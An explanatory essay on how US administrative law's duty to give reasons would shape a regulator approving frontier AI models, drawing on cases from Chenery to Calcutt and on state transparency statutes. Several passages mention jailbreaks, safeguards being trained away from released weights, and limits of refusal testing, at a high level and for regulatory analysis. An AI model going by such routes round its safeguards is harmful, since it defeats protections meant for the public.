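# What a duty to give reasons would mean for regulators approving frontier AI models

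## What approval and reasoned decision mean

Under US administrative law, a federal agency must justify each decision with the reasons it gave and the evidence it had at the time. If it cannot, a court can cancel the decision or send it back to the agency. This duty to give reasons covers decisions as different as power project licences and disability claims. It would also apply to an agency that decided whether a company may release a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. As of December 2026, no US statute requires approval before a frontier model's release, so any account of what courts would expect is a projection from the law on other products.

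### Agencies, rules and single decisions

Congress creates federal agencies by statute, and an agency has only the powers Congress gives it. The Congressional Research Service, in *An Introduction to Judicial Review of Federal Agency Action* (2025), sorts agencies' work into writing rules that bind the public, bringing enforcement actions, and deciding who gets a benefit or a licence. The Administrative Procedure Act (APA), which Congress passed in 1946 after the New Deal had multiplied the agencies, sets default procedures for this work and lets people harmed by an agency sue it. The Act covers nearly the whole executive branch, but the Supreme Court has held that it does not cover the President. This matters for AI because much federal AI policy has come as executive orders. A developer generally cannot use the APA to challenge an order itself, only what an agency does under it.

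Most agency decisions are either rules or adjudications. A rule applies to everyone in a class. One might say, for example, that no developer may release a model above a given capability threshold until it has passed certain tests. To make a rule, an agency normally publishes a proposal in the Federal Register (the government's daily journal), takes public comments, answers the significant ones, and publishes the final text with a statement of its basis and purpose. The final rule may not differ so much from the proposal that the people it binds had no fair chance to comment. An agency can skip these steps for good cause, such as an emergency that makes them impracticable.

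An adjudication settles the position of one party. Refusing a company's application because its model does not meet the threshold rule would be an adjudication, and so would granting or withdrawing an approval. Some statutes require a formal hearing on the record, and a court then asks whether substantial evidence supports the agency's findings, meaning enough relevant evidence for a reasonable mind to accept them. Otherwise, the procedure is looser and the court applies the APA's general test, the arbitrary-and-capricious standard.

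An approval regime is a law that bars the release of a product until a regulator permits it. The regulator would almost certainly write a rule on which models need approval and what evidence an applicant must supply, and then decide applications one at a time. A developer whose application was refused could challenge the rule or the way the regulator applied it.

### What a court can do with a decision

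A court will hear an APA case only against final agency action. The agency must have finished deciding, and its decision must have legal consequences. Refusing an application clearly meets both conditions. An agency that tests a model and gives its findings to the developer, without ruling on anything, has probably not taken final action. A voluntary testing scheme can therefore strongly influence a model's release without producing anything a court can review.

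The person suing also needs standing, meaning a concrete injury of their own that the agency's action caused and a court could remedy. A developer whose product was blocked has such an injury, but someone who simply thinks an approval was reckless usually does not. The Congressional Research Service notes that standing often bars suits on behalf of the public interest. Courts also presume that they may not review an agency's decision not to act against a violator, unless the statute gives guidelines for enforcement. These doctrines make it easier to challenge a regulator for stopping a model than for letting one through. Congress could reduce this imbalance by writing duties to act into the statute, but it could not remove the constitutional requirements for standing.

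If the case gets past these hurdles, the court can uphold the decision, vacate it (cancel it) or remand it (send it back to the agency for more work). Sometimes a court remands a decision but leaves it in force while the agency repairs its explanation. The U.S. Code's *Scope of review* (2011), the APA section that governs this review, requires a court to "hold unlawful and set aside" arbitrary action and to compel action that an agency has unlawfully withheld or unreasonably delayed, so a regulator could not avoid review by never answering an application. A court cannot award money damages under the Act.

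Under an approval regime, vacatur would help those challenging an approval more than a developer challenging a refusal. Vacating an approval removes the permission to release the model, but vacating a refusal doesn't grant permission, because the default is that the model stays unreleased. The developer wins only a new decision, which could be worth little for a product that may be obsolete in a year.

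### The duty, and the questions around it

The duty to give reasons requires an agency to examine the relevant evidence and show what the Supreme Court, in its 1983 *State Farm* decision, called a "rational connection between the facts found and the choice made". The agency must do this when it decides, because under a rule that goes back to the *Chenery* case of 1943, a court judges a decision only on the grounds the agency itself gave. An agency fails if it relies on factors Congress did not mean it to consider, ignores an important aspect of the problem, gives an explanation that contradicts its own evidence, or reaches a result too implausible to attribute to expertise. It also fails if it states a conclusion without giving reasons.

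A duty to give reasons does not require the agency to be right. If a regulator refuses a model because it "poses an unacceptable cyber risk" and writes nothing more, the refusal is open to legal challenge even if the model is dangerous. If a regulator approves a model after tests found two serious failures, and explains why the developer's fix deals with both, the approval may well survive a challenge, even if the model later does harm that nobody had reason to expect.

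A court may ask three questions about an agency's decision: whether the agency had the authority to make it, whether it followed the required procedure, and whether it reasoned adequately. These questions are easy to confuse.

The question of authority is whether the statute allowed the decision at all. Since the Supreme Court's *Loper Bright* decision of 2024, judges have decided this themselves, without deferring to the agency's reading of the statute. For powers of great economic and political significance, they also look for clear authorisation from Congress. An agency that tried to base an approval requirement for AI on an old statute would therefore probably lose before a court considered its reasons. According to a Just Security commentary on the June 2026 executive order on frontier models, the administration could not lawfully have imposed a mandatory permit without an existing statute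 to support it or a new one from Congress.

Procedure covers the steps that the APA, the relevant statute and the agency's own regulations require. Courts enforce those steps but may not add others.

An agency that loses in court because it lacked authority usually has to stop, while one that skipped a step or explained itself badly can redo the work properly and quite possibly reach the same result. The duty to give reasons is in that sense a weak constraint on what an agency decides, but a much stronger one on how it decides and how much evidence it must gather first.

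### Four kinds of AI oversight

People use the word "licensing" loosely for several ways of overseeing AI, and the duty to give reasons bears on them very differently.

- Disclosure duties make a developer publish information about its model and its safety practices. No official decides whether the model may go out.
- Testing before release gives a government body or an outside evaluator early access to run evaluations, that is, tests of what a model can do, how it behaves or how well its safeguards hold. The developer keeps the final choice.
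- Approval before release moves that choice to a regulator. Until the regulator says yes, the answer is no.
- A power to stop a released model leaves the developer free to launch and lets officials intervene afterwards.

Only approval guarantees a reviewable decision on every model. A stop order is also a decision, but officials choose whether to issue one.

Most US experience is with disclosure, and it comes from the states. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, has been in force since January 1, 2026. According to Mayer Brown (2025), a law firm, it applies to general-purpose models that took more than 10^26 computing operations to train, with heavier duties for developers whose annual revenue exceeds $500 million. The California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* requires these large developers to publish, and comply with,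 a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risk. By the time a large developer deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model, it must also publish a report that summarises its risk assessments and their results. It may redact trade secrets and security-sensitive details but must keep the full text for five years. Under the California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*, the attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, including when a developer breaks its own framework. The law does not require anyone to approve a model before it is deployed. A committee analysis for the California Assembly called the approach "very light-touch" and much narrower than SB 1047, a bill Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in the previous session.

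New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that amendments in 2026 brought the act into line with California's law. The duties in the New York State Senate's *Transparency requirements* (2026) now match California's almost word for word. New York also has a registration requirement that resembles a licence. Under the New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026), no large developer may develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file. The statement covers the company's names, addresses, owners and contact people, and no official assesses a model's safety before accepting it. The penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day.

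Illinois went further in July 2026 with a statute that Levi, Ridgway and colleagues' *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) identifies as the first to make developers hire an independent third party each year to audit their compliance. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027, but Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) says the audits start a year later, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The auditor cannot block a release. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) treats the three statutes as a de facto national standard because frontier developers operate nationwide. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) defends disclosure as the right place to start because the technology changes faster than prescriptive rules can follow.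 That is a fair argument against detailed rules, but it has less force against case-by-case approval, where a regulator can examine the specific model under review.

Federal testing is voluntary on paper. The June 2026 order invites developers to give the government up to 30 days' early access and disclaims any authority for mandatory licensing. Some observers doubt that practice matches the text, and Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, calls the result a "de facto" licensing system.

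A power to stop a released model arguably also exists. In June 2026 the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a model it had already launched, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The administration relied on export-control law, which an essay on the Harvard Law Review blog suggests is "a strained fit" for the purpose. Approval before release, the remaining kind, exists only in bills. The MONITOR Act is the clearest example among those surveyed in *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

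### Why a frontier model is hard to approve

Regulators routinely approve dangerous products, but frontier models are harder to approve, partly because they have no fixed use. A drug regulator can ask whether a drug is safe and effective for a named condition, but California's definition of a frontier model requires that the developer designed it for general output and that it can adapt to a wide range of tasks. California also requires developers to list a model's intended uses, but the list does not limit what customers do with it. This makes it hard to meet a duty to consider every important aspect of the problem, because a challenger can always point to a use the agency never discussed. The likely solution is for the statute or the regulator to narrow the question to a few named risks and defend that choice. In the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation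 and Security* (2026), the President ordered classified benchmarks that are similarly narrow, measuring only cyber capabilities.

A model's safeguards also change or fail after the regulator has reviewed them. The developer updates the model, and users find jailbreaks, which are inputs that get past the safeguards. Anyone who obtains the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, may be able to train the safeguards away. California's law deals with updates by requiring a new report for a "substantially modified" model, but it leaves each large developer to describe how it decides whether a change is substantial. Jailbreaks are harder to legislate for. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* attributes the June 2026 suspension to a jailbreak report, apparently from Amazon, that arrived after launch. A court judges an approval on the evidence available when it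 was given, so later discoveries like this would not by themselves make the approval unlawful. But the approval would be out of date, and a regulator without the power to reopen its decisions could not revise or withdraw it.

Testing can only sample a model's behaviour. Suppose an evaluator sends a model 10,000 independent requests for help with some kind of attack and the model refuses every one. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n trials is (1 − p)^n. Setting that equal to 5% gives p of roughly 3/n, so the evaluator can be 95% confident only that the rate is below about 3 in 10,000. At a million such requests a day, that still allows around 300 failures daily. This bound holds only if the test requests resemble the ones real users will send, and attackers work hard to send different ones. The Congressional Research Service also warns that the government's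 review window may be too short to identify the risks. A regulator that cited test results with no failures would therefore still have to explain why the number and choice of requests were enough to judge the model's behaviour in use.

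## Why reasons must be given at the time, 1943 to 2023

Under the *Chenery* rule, the regulator would have to give that explanation when it made its decision. The Supreme Court set the rule in a dispute over shares in a utility company and extended it over the next eighty years in cases about trucking, a city park, a bank, the census and immigration. Two of these are close to the disputes an approval regime would produce, because rivals challenged a licence that an agency had granted in the trucking case and applicants challenged a refusal in the bank case.

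### The Chenery cases

In 1937 the Federal Water Service Corporation, a utility holding company, asked the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to approve its reorganisation. While the SEC considered one plan after another, the company's managers bought 12,407 of its preferred shares on the open market. The fourth plan would have converted those shares into more than 10% of the new company's common stock. The SEC found no fraud and accepted that the managers had paid a fair price. It still required them to surrender the shares at cost plus 4% interest, because it believed courts had long forbidden people in positions of trust to trade like this.

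In *SEC v. Chenery Corp* (1943), the Supreme Court held that past court decisions did not bar managers from trading in their company's shares during a reorganisation, as the SEC had claimed. By then the SEC's lawyers had a better argument. They said that managers control the timing of a reorganisation, and that the SEC's long experience of reorganisations justified a strict rule against their trading. Justice Felix Frankfurter, writing for the majority, agreed that Congress had given the SEC the power to act on such grounds. But the SEC had not based its order on them, so the Court would not uphold the order for those reasons.

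An appeals court usually upholds a lower court that reached the right result for the wrong reason, because sending the case back would waste time. Frankfurter distinguished agency orders from lower-court rulings because Congress had asked the SEC, not the courts, to judge what was fair to investors. Judges who upheld the order on a ground the SEC had not adopted would be making that judgement themselves, much as an appeals court would if it decided a question of fact that belonged to a jury.

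The opinion also hints that the case would have been different if the SEC had put its experience into a general rule. In a letter to the Chief Justice nine days before the decision, Frankfurter (1943) agreed that this would have created "a totally different situation", but he preferred to convey the point "by innuendo" so that the SEC would not feel pushed into writing a rule. An AI regulator could publish a rule in advance explaining why a given level of help with cyberattacks is unacceptable. When it refused a model, it could then concentrate on showing that the model reached that level.

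In 1945 the SEC reached the same result again, this time reasoning from its own experience that managers who buy shares during a reorganisation have a conflict of interest even if they behave well, and that proving the absence of harm would be practically impossible. The Supreme Court upheld this second order in 1947. Justice Frank Murphy, who had dissented in the first case, wrote that the earlier ruling had rejected only the SEC's reasons. The SEC then had to "deal with the problem afresh", but it was free to reach the same result. Murphy added that an agency must state the basis for its decision clearly enough that a court does not have to guess.

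The 1947 decision also let the SEC announce a new standard in a single case and apply it to past conduct, if the benefit outweighed the unfairness. That would help an AI regulator, which is bound to meet dangers that its rules do not mention. In a scornful dissent, Justice Robert Jackson pointed out that the order, the evidence and the legislation were all the same as before, and that the Court was deferring to the SEC's experience of "a problem with which it had never before been confronted".

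### A reason supplied by lawyers

The trucking case began in 1956, when the Teamsters union was trying to organise small carriers in Nebraska and induced many larger carriers to refuse the small carriers' freight. The small carriers formed a company and applied to the Interstate Commerce Commission for a licence to run their own interstate service. The Commission's examiner recommended refusal, but the Commission granted part of the application. When opponents argued that it could instead order the larger carriers to accept the freight, the Commission replied that the availability of other remedies did not "alter the situation".

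Rival carriers and the union sued, and the Commission's lawyers argued that such an order would not have worked. In *Burlington Truck Lines v. United States* (1962), Justice Byron White wrote for the Supreme Court that the Commission had made no such finding, and that courts may not accept "appellate counsel's *post hoc* rationalizations for agency action". A post-hoc rationalisation is a reason first offered after the decision, usually by a lawyer in court. White added that the evidence would not have supported the lawyers' reason anyway. The "rational connection" test that *State Farm* later made famous also comes from his opinion.

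An opponent might use Burlington to attack the approval of a frontier model. Suppose the regulator could approve a model for everyone or only for vetted users, and outside experts had urged it to limit approval to vetted users. If it approved general release without explaining why the narrower option was inadequate, its lawyers could not supply the explanation later in court.

The Court gave another ground for its decision, which fits less neatly with judging an agency on what it knew at the time. Four months after the Commission granted the licence, Congress restricted this kind of boycott, and the Court held that the lower court should have sent the case back for that reason alone. A later event cannot supply an agency's missing reasons, but a big enough change may justify making the agency decide again. A challenger would probably cite this ruling if someone found a serious jailbreak while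 a case about an AI approval was pending. That argument would be harder to win, because a new statute is a much clearer change than a disputed test result.

### The record

The bar on new reasons would achieve little if an agency could support its old reasons with new evidence. The Supreme Court addressed this problem after the Secretary of Transportation approved a six-lane motorway through a park in Memphis. Federal law allowed him to fund it only if no "feasible and prudent" alternative existed, but he announced his approval without explaining why no other route met that test. When residents and conservation groups sued, the department defended the decision with sworn statements written for the lawsuit, and two lower courts relied on them.

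In *Citizens To Preserve Overton Park v. Volpe* (1971), Justice Thurgood Marshall rejected affidavits prepared for the litigation as post-hoc rationalisations. The Administrative Procedure Act (APA) requires courts to review the "whole record", which Marshall read as the full administrative record, meaning the documents and evidence before the Secretary of Transportation at the time of the decision. Brandon, in a law review article, calls limiting review to this record a "truism of administrative law".

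But the Secretary had given no reasons, and the documents alone might not reveal them. Marshall therefore let the trial court question the officials involved, or accept a new written explanation from the Secretary and read it critically. But where an agency did explain itself at the time, he ruled that a challenger could question officials about their thinking only after making a strong showing of bad faith or improper behaviour.

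Two years later the Court applied the same approach to a refused application. In 1967 a group asked the Comptroller of the Currency, the official who charters national banks, for permission to open one in Hartsville, South Carolina. He refused in a brief letter, writing that the factors in support of a new bank "are not favorable". They asked him to reconsider. After another field examination he refused again, explaining that he had been "unable to reach a favorable conclusion as to the need factor". He listed five local institutions and their deposits, which totaled about $40 million, but did not explain why these meant that another bank was not needed.

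The appeals court thought this explanation too unclear to review and ordered a trial, at which both sides could bring new evidence and the judge would make his own findings. The Supreme Court ruled out the trial in *Camp v. Pitts* (1973). It held that a court that cannot follow an agency's explanation should get a fuller one from the agency, through sworn statements or testimony, rather than decide the application itself.

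The justices also found more in the letters than the appeals court had. The explanation "may have been curt", but it gave the deciding reason, which was that a new bank would be uneconomic given the town's needs and existing services. The refusal could be upheld only on that finding. The justices sent the case back for the appeals court to determine whether the record supported the finding and how much more explanation it needed. If the record did not support it, the refusal had to go back to the Comptroller.

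*Camp* establishes that a short refusal letter can fix the ground on which the agency must defend itself. The case is sometimes taken to mean that such a letter is also good enough as an explanation, but that reading goes a little too far, because the Comptroller had not contested the ruling that his explanation was inadequate.

Suppose an AI regulator refused to approve a model and explained in two sentences that the model's safeguards too often failed to block requests for help with pathogens. If the developer challenged the refusal in court, the regulator could explain how it had read the test results, but it could not defend the refusal by citing the model's hacking ability instead. The court would not normally consider better tests that the developer ran after the refusal either, so the developer would have to submit them to the regulator in a new application.

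The APA requires an agency to state its grounds briefly when it denies a written application, but not when it grants one outside a formal hearing. If an agency approves something without stating its reasons, a court may later have to try to reconstruct them, as happened with the Memphis motorway. If Congress wanted a published explanation for every model the regulator approved, it should write that into the statute.

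### When a court will look outside the record

Lower courts have since developed several exceptions to record-bound review, meaning review in which the court looks only at the administrative record:

- If a challenger makes a strong showing of bad faith, the court may order testimony from officials or the release of internal documents.
- A court may hear an expert explain technical terms or a complex subject. In an AI case, an expert could describe how testers try to break a model's safeguards, but could not use this exception to present a new attempt.
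- If the agency left out documents that it had considered, the court can order it to complete the record.
- A court may also admit material that it needs to work out whether the agency considered all the relevant factors. In a Forest Service case on FindLaw, the trial court admitted extra sworn statements and then ruled for the agency, so this exception does not help only challengers.

Disputes over missing documents can take up much of a case. Gavoor (2018) describes a suit against the Department of Homeland Security in which the government filed what it considered the complete record and the plaintiffs replied that thousands of pages were missing. Five weeks after the suit began, the judge ordered the department to complete the record. The judge later acknowledged that the Supreme Court has never defined the "whole record" for informal decisions. Currey, in the *Yale Law Journal*, finds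 that both courts and agencies put records together inconsistently. In an AI case, the two sides might well fight over whether the record should include raw transcripts of test runs and evaluators' draft reports.

### False reasons and late ones

The best-known recent use of the bad-faith exception concerned the 2020 census. Wilbur Ross, the Secretary of Commerce, decided to add a citizenship question. According to NWPB's *Supreme Court Leaves Citizenship Question Blocked For Now From 2020 Census*, he overruled the unanimous advice of the Census Bureau's experts. His stated reason was that the Justice Department needed the data to enforce the Voting Rights Act. But internal documents showed that he had wanted the question since early in his tenure, and that his staff had looked for another department to request it.

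In the Supreme Court's *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), Chief Justice John Roberts held that Ross was entitled to weigh the evidence differently from his experts, but that his decision failed because his stated reason was a pretext. Justice Samuel Alito objected in a dissent, quoted in WRAL's *Supreme Court Leaves Citizenship Question on Census in Doubt*, that judges have no business asking whether an official's reasons were "his only reasons or his real reasons".

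Alito is right that officials often have several motives, and the majority agreed that an unstated political motive does not by itself invalidate a decision. The census case was unusual because the stated reason seemed to have played no real part in the decision. A developer in open conflict with the government, as Anthropic was when it sued the Department of War in 2026, would look for similar evidence that the regulator's stated reason was not the real one. The head of an AI regulator could overrule the evaluators, but would have to give the true reason.

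A year later, in *Department of Homeland Security v. Regents of the University of California*, the Court considered what an agency may do when its reasons are genuine but inadequate. Deferred Action for Childhood Arrivals (DACA) gave undocumented people who had come to the United States as children renewable two-year protection from removal. About 700,000 people had used it (Wolfman, 2021). In September 2017 Elaine Duke, the acting Secretary of Homeland Security, ended the programme because the attorney general had concluded that it was unlawful. A trial judge found her explanation inadequate and gave the department a chance to improve it. Nine months after Duke's decision, her successor, Kirstjen Nielsen, issued a memo adding several policy reasons.

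In *Department of Homeland Security v. Regents of the University of California* (2020), the Supreme Court majority refused to consider most of what Nielsen had written. After a court sends a decision back, an agency can either explain its original reasoning more fully or make a new decision with new reasons. Nielsen had left Duke's decision in place, so she could only elaborate on Duke's reasons, but the reasons she gave bore little relationship to them.

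Justice Brett Kavanaugh thought the Court should have considered Nielsen's memo. According to the Federalist Society's summary of his opinion, the memo reasonably explained the end of the programme and should have been enough. He read the bar on late reasons as applying to lawyers' arguments, not to reasons given by the head of the department, as Nielsen was. Eidelson (2020), in *Unbundling DACA and Unpacking Regents*, defended the majority, though he had co-written a brief for the programme's defenders. The majority had the stronger position, because an agency head who could add reasons at any point could wait to see the challengers' case and then write a memo to defeat it.

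In *Biden v. Texas*, which the Supreme Court decided in 2022, the same department had taken the option that Nielsen passed up. In June 2021 it ended a policy of making some asylum seekers wait in Mexico, and a trial court found its explanation inadequate. Secretary Alejandro Mayorkas then issued a new decision in October 2021, with the same result but a much longer explanation. The states suing argued that he was merely defending a choice he had already made. The Court held that the October decision was a new action, which he could support with new reasons, and that his earlier preference did not count against it.

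The choice could matter a great deal to an AI regulator. Suppose it refused a model because of cyber risk and a court found its explanation inadequate, but evaluators had since discovered that the model could help people make biological weapons. The regulator could not rely on that discovery if it only elaborated on its original reasons. It could if it made a new decision, but it would then have to follow the statute's procedures again, which would probably include letting the developer respond.

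### Sending a decision back, and cancelling it

Courts are sometimes tempted not to send a case back to the agency when they think they know what it will decide. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), a bank regulator, banned the former head of a Michigan bank from the industry and fined him $125,000. An appeals court found two legal errors in the FDIC's decision but upheld the penalties because it thought the evidence supported them anyway. In *Harry C. Calcutt, III v. Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation* (2023), the Supreme Court reversed that ruling without hearing argument. Even the government's lawyer agreed that the case should have gone back to the FDIC (Howe, 2023, *Justices rule on challenge to FDIC order*).

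The Court left a narrow exception, quoted in Notice & Comment's *Chenery in the Trenches*, for cases where there is "not the slightest uncertainty" about the outcome. A court may not need to send such a case back to the agency. The exception's narrowness limits when an agency can plead harmless error, a mistake that did not affect the result. If a statute required a regulator to refuse any model whose developer had not filed test results, a muddled explanation for refusing such a model might be harmless. If the statute instead required the regulator to judge whether a risk was acceptable, a court could rarely be that sure what the regulator would decide.

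A court that sends a decision back to an agency must also settle whether the decision stays in force in the meantime. The leading case is *Allied-Signal v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, which the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., decided in 1993. Congress had told the Commission to recover almost all of its budget through fees on the companies and institutions it licensed. The Commission exempted non-profit educational institutions, partly because they could not easily pass the fees on to customers. Allied-Signal, a uranium processor, argued that it could not pass them on either, and the court found that the Commission had not adequately explained the difference in treatment.

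The court nevertheless left the fees in place. It considered how far the flaw cast doubt on the agency's choice and how disruptive vacating the fees would be. The Commission might still be able to justify the difference, and vacating the fees would have forced it to refund money it might never collect again. Some judges reject this practice because the APA directs courts to "set aside" unlawful action and mentions no alternative.

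If hospitals and software companies already depended on an approved model, a court applying *Allied-Signal* might hesitate to cancel the approval over a gap in the explanation. It should hesitate much less if the gap concerned whether the safeguards worked at all. If the developer had published the model's weights, cancelling the approval would not recall copies people had already downloaded, so a challenger would need to ask the court to suspend the approval before release.

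### Does the rule only produce more paper?

Justice Hugo Black made the main objection to the rule in his dissent in the first *Chenery* case. He thought the SEC's reasons were clear enough. The Court could make it "use more words", but he could not see what they would add, and he feared that judges would demand detailed findings to impose their own policies. He was partly right, since the SEC reached the same result again, and the managers finally lost almost six years after the original order. The asylum policy followed the same pattern, but more quickly.

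However, agencies do not always reach the same decision again. SCOTUSblog noted that the census ruling left the Commerce Department free to try again, but the government had said it needed to finalise the questionnaire within days. It gave up, and the census went ahead without the question. DACA outlasted the administration that had tried to end it. In a 1990 study of cases that appeals courts had sent back to agencies, Peter Schuck and Donald Elliott found that challengers won major changes in about 40% of them, so the process was more than a formality, even if the agency mostly got its way.

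The rule is also meant to influence agencies that never end up in court. If lawyers could supply the reasons later, an agency could decide carelessly and leave them to find a justification. In an AI case, people who had not run the tests or read the results would then be making the judgement. Under the rule, the regulator has to involve its experts before it decides.

In *Regents*, Roberts gave accountability as a further reason for the rule, because the public can respond to an agency's reasons only if it knows them in time. Duke had presented the end of DACA as legally required, while Nielsen later presented it partly as a policy choice, for which voters could hold the administration responsible. Timely reasons are also easier to trust, because officials have not yet had the chance to fit them to a lawsuit.

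Black's worry about length is harder to dismiss. Frankfurter wrote that the SEC did not have to explain itself with "artistic refinement", and the Comptroller's curt letters were enough to identify his reason. But an agency cannot predict which omission will lead a court to set its decision aside, so it has good reason to write about everything. A regulator with only a few weeks to assess a frontier model would have to spend some of that time writing instead of testing.

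## Scientific uncertainty in court, 1975 to 1983

Agencies often have to justify their decisions before the science is settled. Between 1975 and 1983, US courts ruled on cases about asbestos-like fibres, leaded petrol, benzene, foam insulation and nuclear waste. In each case, researchers disagreed about the danger or had barely measured it. The courts allowed some of the government's measures and struck down others. Their rulings depended more on whether the evidence supported the specific claim officials had made than on how much evidence there was. None of these cases concerned software, so applying them to AI is an extrapolation.

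### Acting without proof of harm

From 1955 the Reserve Mining Company processed iron ore at Silver Bay, Minnesota, and flushed the waste into Lake Superior, eventually about 67,000 tons a day. Duluth and other towns took their drinking water from the lake. In 1973 the federal and state governments, which were suing the company, argued that the waste contained fibres much like asbestos, which researchers had linked to cancer in workers who inhaled it. Nobody knew whether swallowing the fibres was also dangerous. After 139 days of trial, a judge ordered the company to stop its discharges at once, which meant closing the plant.

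In *Reserve Mining Company v. Environmental Protection Agency* (1975), the Eighth Circuit, a federal appeals court, agreed that the discharges were a health hazard the law could stop, but not that the danger was imminent. It gave the company a reasonable time to move its waste onto land or close, but told it to start reducing its air emissions immediately because the evidence suggested they were the greater threat. According to Resources' *Compromise on Taconite*, the plant accounted for 12% of US iron ore production, so immediate closure would have done serious economic damage.

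The evidence about drinking water was thin. The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, summarised it in *Ethyl Corporation v. Environmental Protection Agency* (1976). Researchers had found no asbestos fibres in long-term residents, animal studies had not settled whether the gut absorbs them, and the link to cancer rested on a theory that asbestos workers had swallowed some of the fibres they inhaled. *Reserve Mining* is an imperfect guide to how courts treat regulators, because the judges were deciding a lawsuit brought by governments, not reviewing an agency's decision. But the D.C. Circuit relied on it heavily in *Ethyl*, where it was reviewing an agency's decision.

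That decision concerned lead in petrol. The Clean Air Act allowed the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to restrict any fuel additive whose emissions "will endanger the public health or welfare". In 1973 the EPA ordered refiners to cut lead over five years to an average of 0.5 grams per gallon. Lead is poisonous in large amounts, but people also take it in from food and old paint, so nobody could isolate the harm from lead in petrol.

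EPA first calculated how much lead people absorbed from food and air. In an earlier experiment, a man who consumed 600 micrograms of lead a day had reached a blood level of 40 micrograms per 100 grams, which EPA treated as a warning sign. People absorb about 10% of the lead they eat, so he was absorbing about 60 micrograms a day. People absorb 20 to 30 micrograms a day from an ordinary diet. EPA estimated that someone who breathed 20 cubic metres of air a day and absorbed 30% of the lead in it would absorb another 30 micrograms if the air contained 5 micrograms per cubic metre (20 × 5 × 0.3 = 30). The air in parts of several large cities contained that much lead.

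Two small experiments supported the calculation. In one, prisoners breathed air with 10.9 micrograms of lead per cubic metre for 18 weeks, and their average blood lead level rose from about 20 to 37. In the other, researchers kept a man in air with 2 micrograms per cubic metre for 160 days and put a traceable form of lead in his food. They worked out that he absorbed about 15 micrograms a day from the air, compared with the 12 that EPA's formula would give. They had preliminary results for only one other person.

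In December 1974 a panel of three judges struck down the lead limits. The ruling required EPA to prove as a matter of fact that lead from vehicles caused a significant health hazard, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's summary, *Ethyl Corporation v. Environmental Protection Agency* (1975). The full court reheard the case and upheld the limits by five votes to four. Judge J. Skelly Wright wrote for the majority that endangering people means threatening them, whether or not anyone is hurt. Danger depends on both probability and severity, so a small chance of grave harm can justify action, and so can a large chance of lesser harm. EPA could draw conclusions from incomplete evidence, but it could not act on "hunches or wild guesses".

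The companies complained that one of the studies had only two subjects, but the court accepted it because the effect was large and EPA had used the study only to support a calculation it had made independently. Wright reasoned that several inconclusive studies can together make a conclusion reasonable if they all support it, so he did not look for a single decisive one. He added that the court might well have upheld a decision not to regulate lead.

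EPA could act early because one section of the Act used the words "will endanger". Another section required an actual "adverse effect" before EPA could list a pollutant, and US law has no general precautionary principle like the EU's. A statute for frontier models would therefore need to specify whether the regulator may refuse a model because it threatens harm or only after someone has shown actual harm.

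Studies begun in 1973 did not confirm any serious threat from Duluth's water, according to EBSCO, while McGarity (2019) considers the removal of lead from petrol a striking success for environmental regulation. Neither outcome affects whether the original precautions were reasonable on the evidence then available.

### Should judges learn the science?

Two of the judges who voted to uphold the lead limits disagreed about how a court should review such decisions. Chief Judge David Bazelon thought that review of scientific evidence by "technically illiterate judges" was dangerously unreliable. He pointed to the panel, which had gone through EPA's studies and declared that the agency had made clear errors, and to the full court, which had been tempted to answer the panel study by study. He feared that judges would reach conclusions that sounded plausible but were simplistic. He wanted them to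 insist on a process that exposed the agency's reasoning to scientists and the public, and made clear when each piece of evidence arrived and how people could comment on it.

Judge Harold Leventhal replied that this amounted to giving up, and summed up his own position as "Restraint, yes, abdication, no." He argued that Congress had given agencies broad powers on the understanding that courts would check how they used them, and that a judge who did not understand the evidence could not tell whether a decision was irrational. Judges already learned enough technology to decide patent cases. They needed only enough background to follow the agency's reasoning, not expertise, and if that proved too hard, Congress could set up specialised courts.

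Leventhal had the better legal argument, because the APA's ban on arbitrary decisions makes no exception for technical ones. In 1976 Bazelon wrote an opinion that sent part of a nuclear waste rule back to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) because its procedures had been inadequate. The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously reversed that ruling in *Vermont Yankee Nuclear Power Corp. v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1978). It held that courts could not make agencies follow more procedures than the statutes required, except in "extremely compelling circumstances". The Environmental Law Reporter's *Vermont Yankee* explains that the decision called into question the D.C. Circuit's long-standing practice of making agencies add procedures such as cross-examination when they wrote rules.

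The Supreme Court sent the case back to the appeals court to decide whether the evidence supported the waste rule. Judges could therefore no longer avoid assessing the science by ordering agencies to improve their procedures.

Under *Vermont Yankee*, a court could not normally order an AI regulator to let developers cross-examine its evaluators or to have a second laboratory repeat a test. Developers would need to get those rights from Congress or the regulator's own rules. A court could still hold that one laboratory's results did not support the regulator's conclusion, which might in practice force the regulator to commission a second test.

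### Benzene and significant risk

Benzene, used to make solvents, detergents and pesticides, can cause leukaemia at high exposures. In 1978 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) cut the limit for workplace air from 10 parts per million (ppm) to 1. Most of its evidence came from exposures well above 10 ppm. For lower levels it had one study, by Dow Chemical, in which 3 of 594 workers had died of leukaemia when the researchers expected 0.2 deaths. The researchers did not consider this proof that low exposures caused leukaemia, because the three had probably worked with other suspect chemicals and no leukaemia deaths had been found among workers with much higher exposures.

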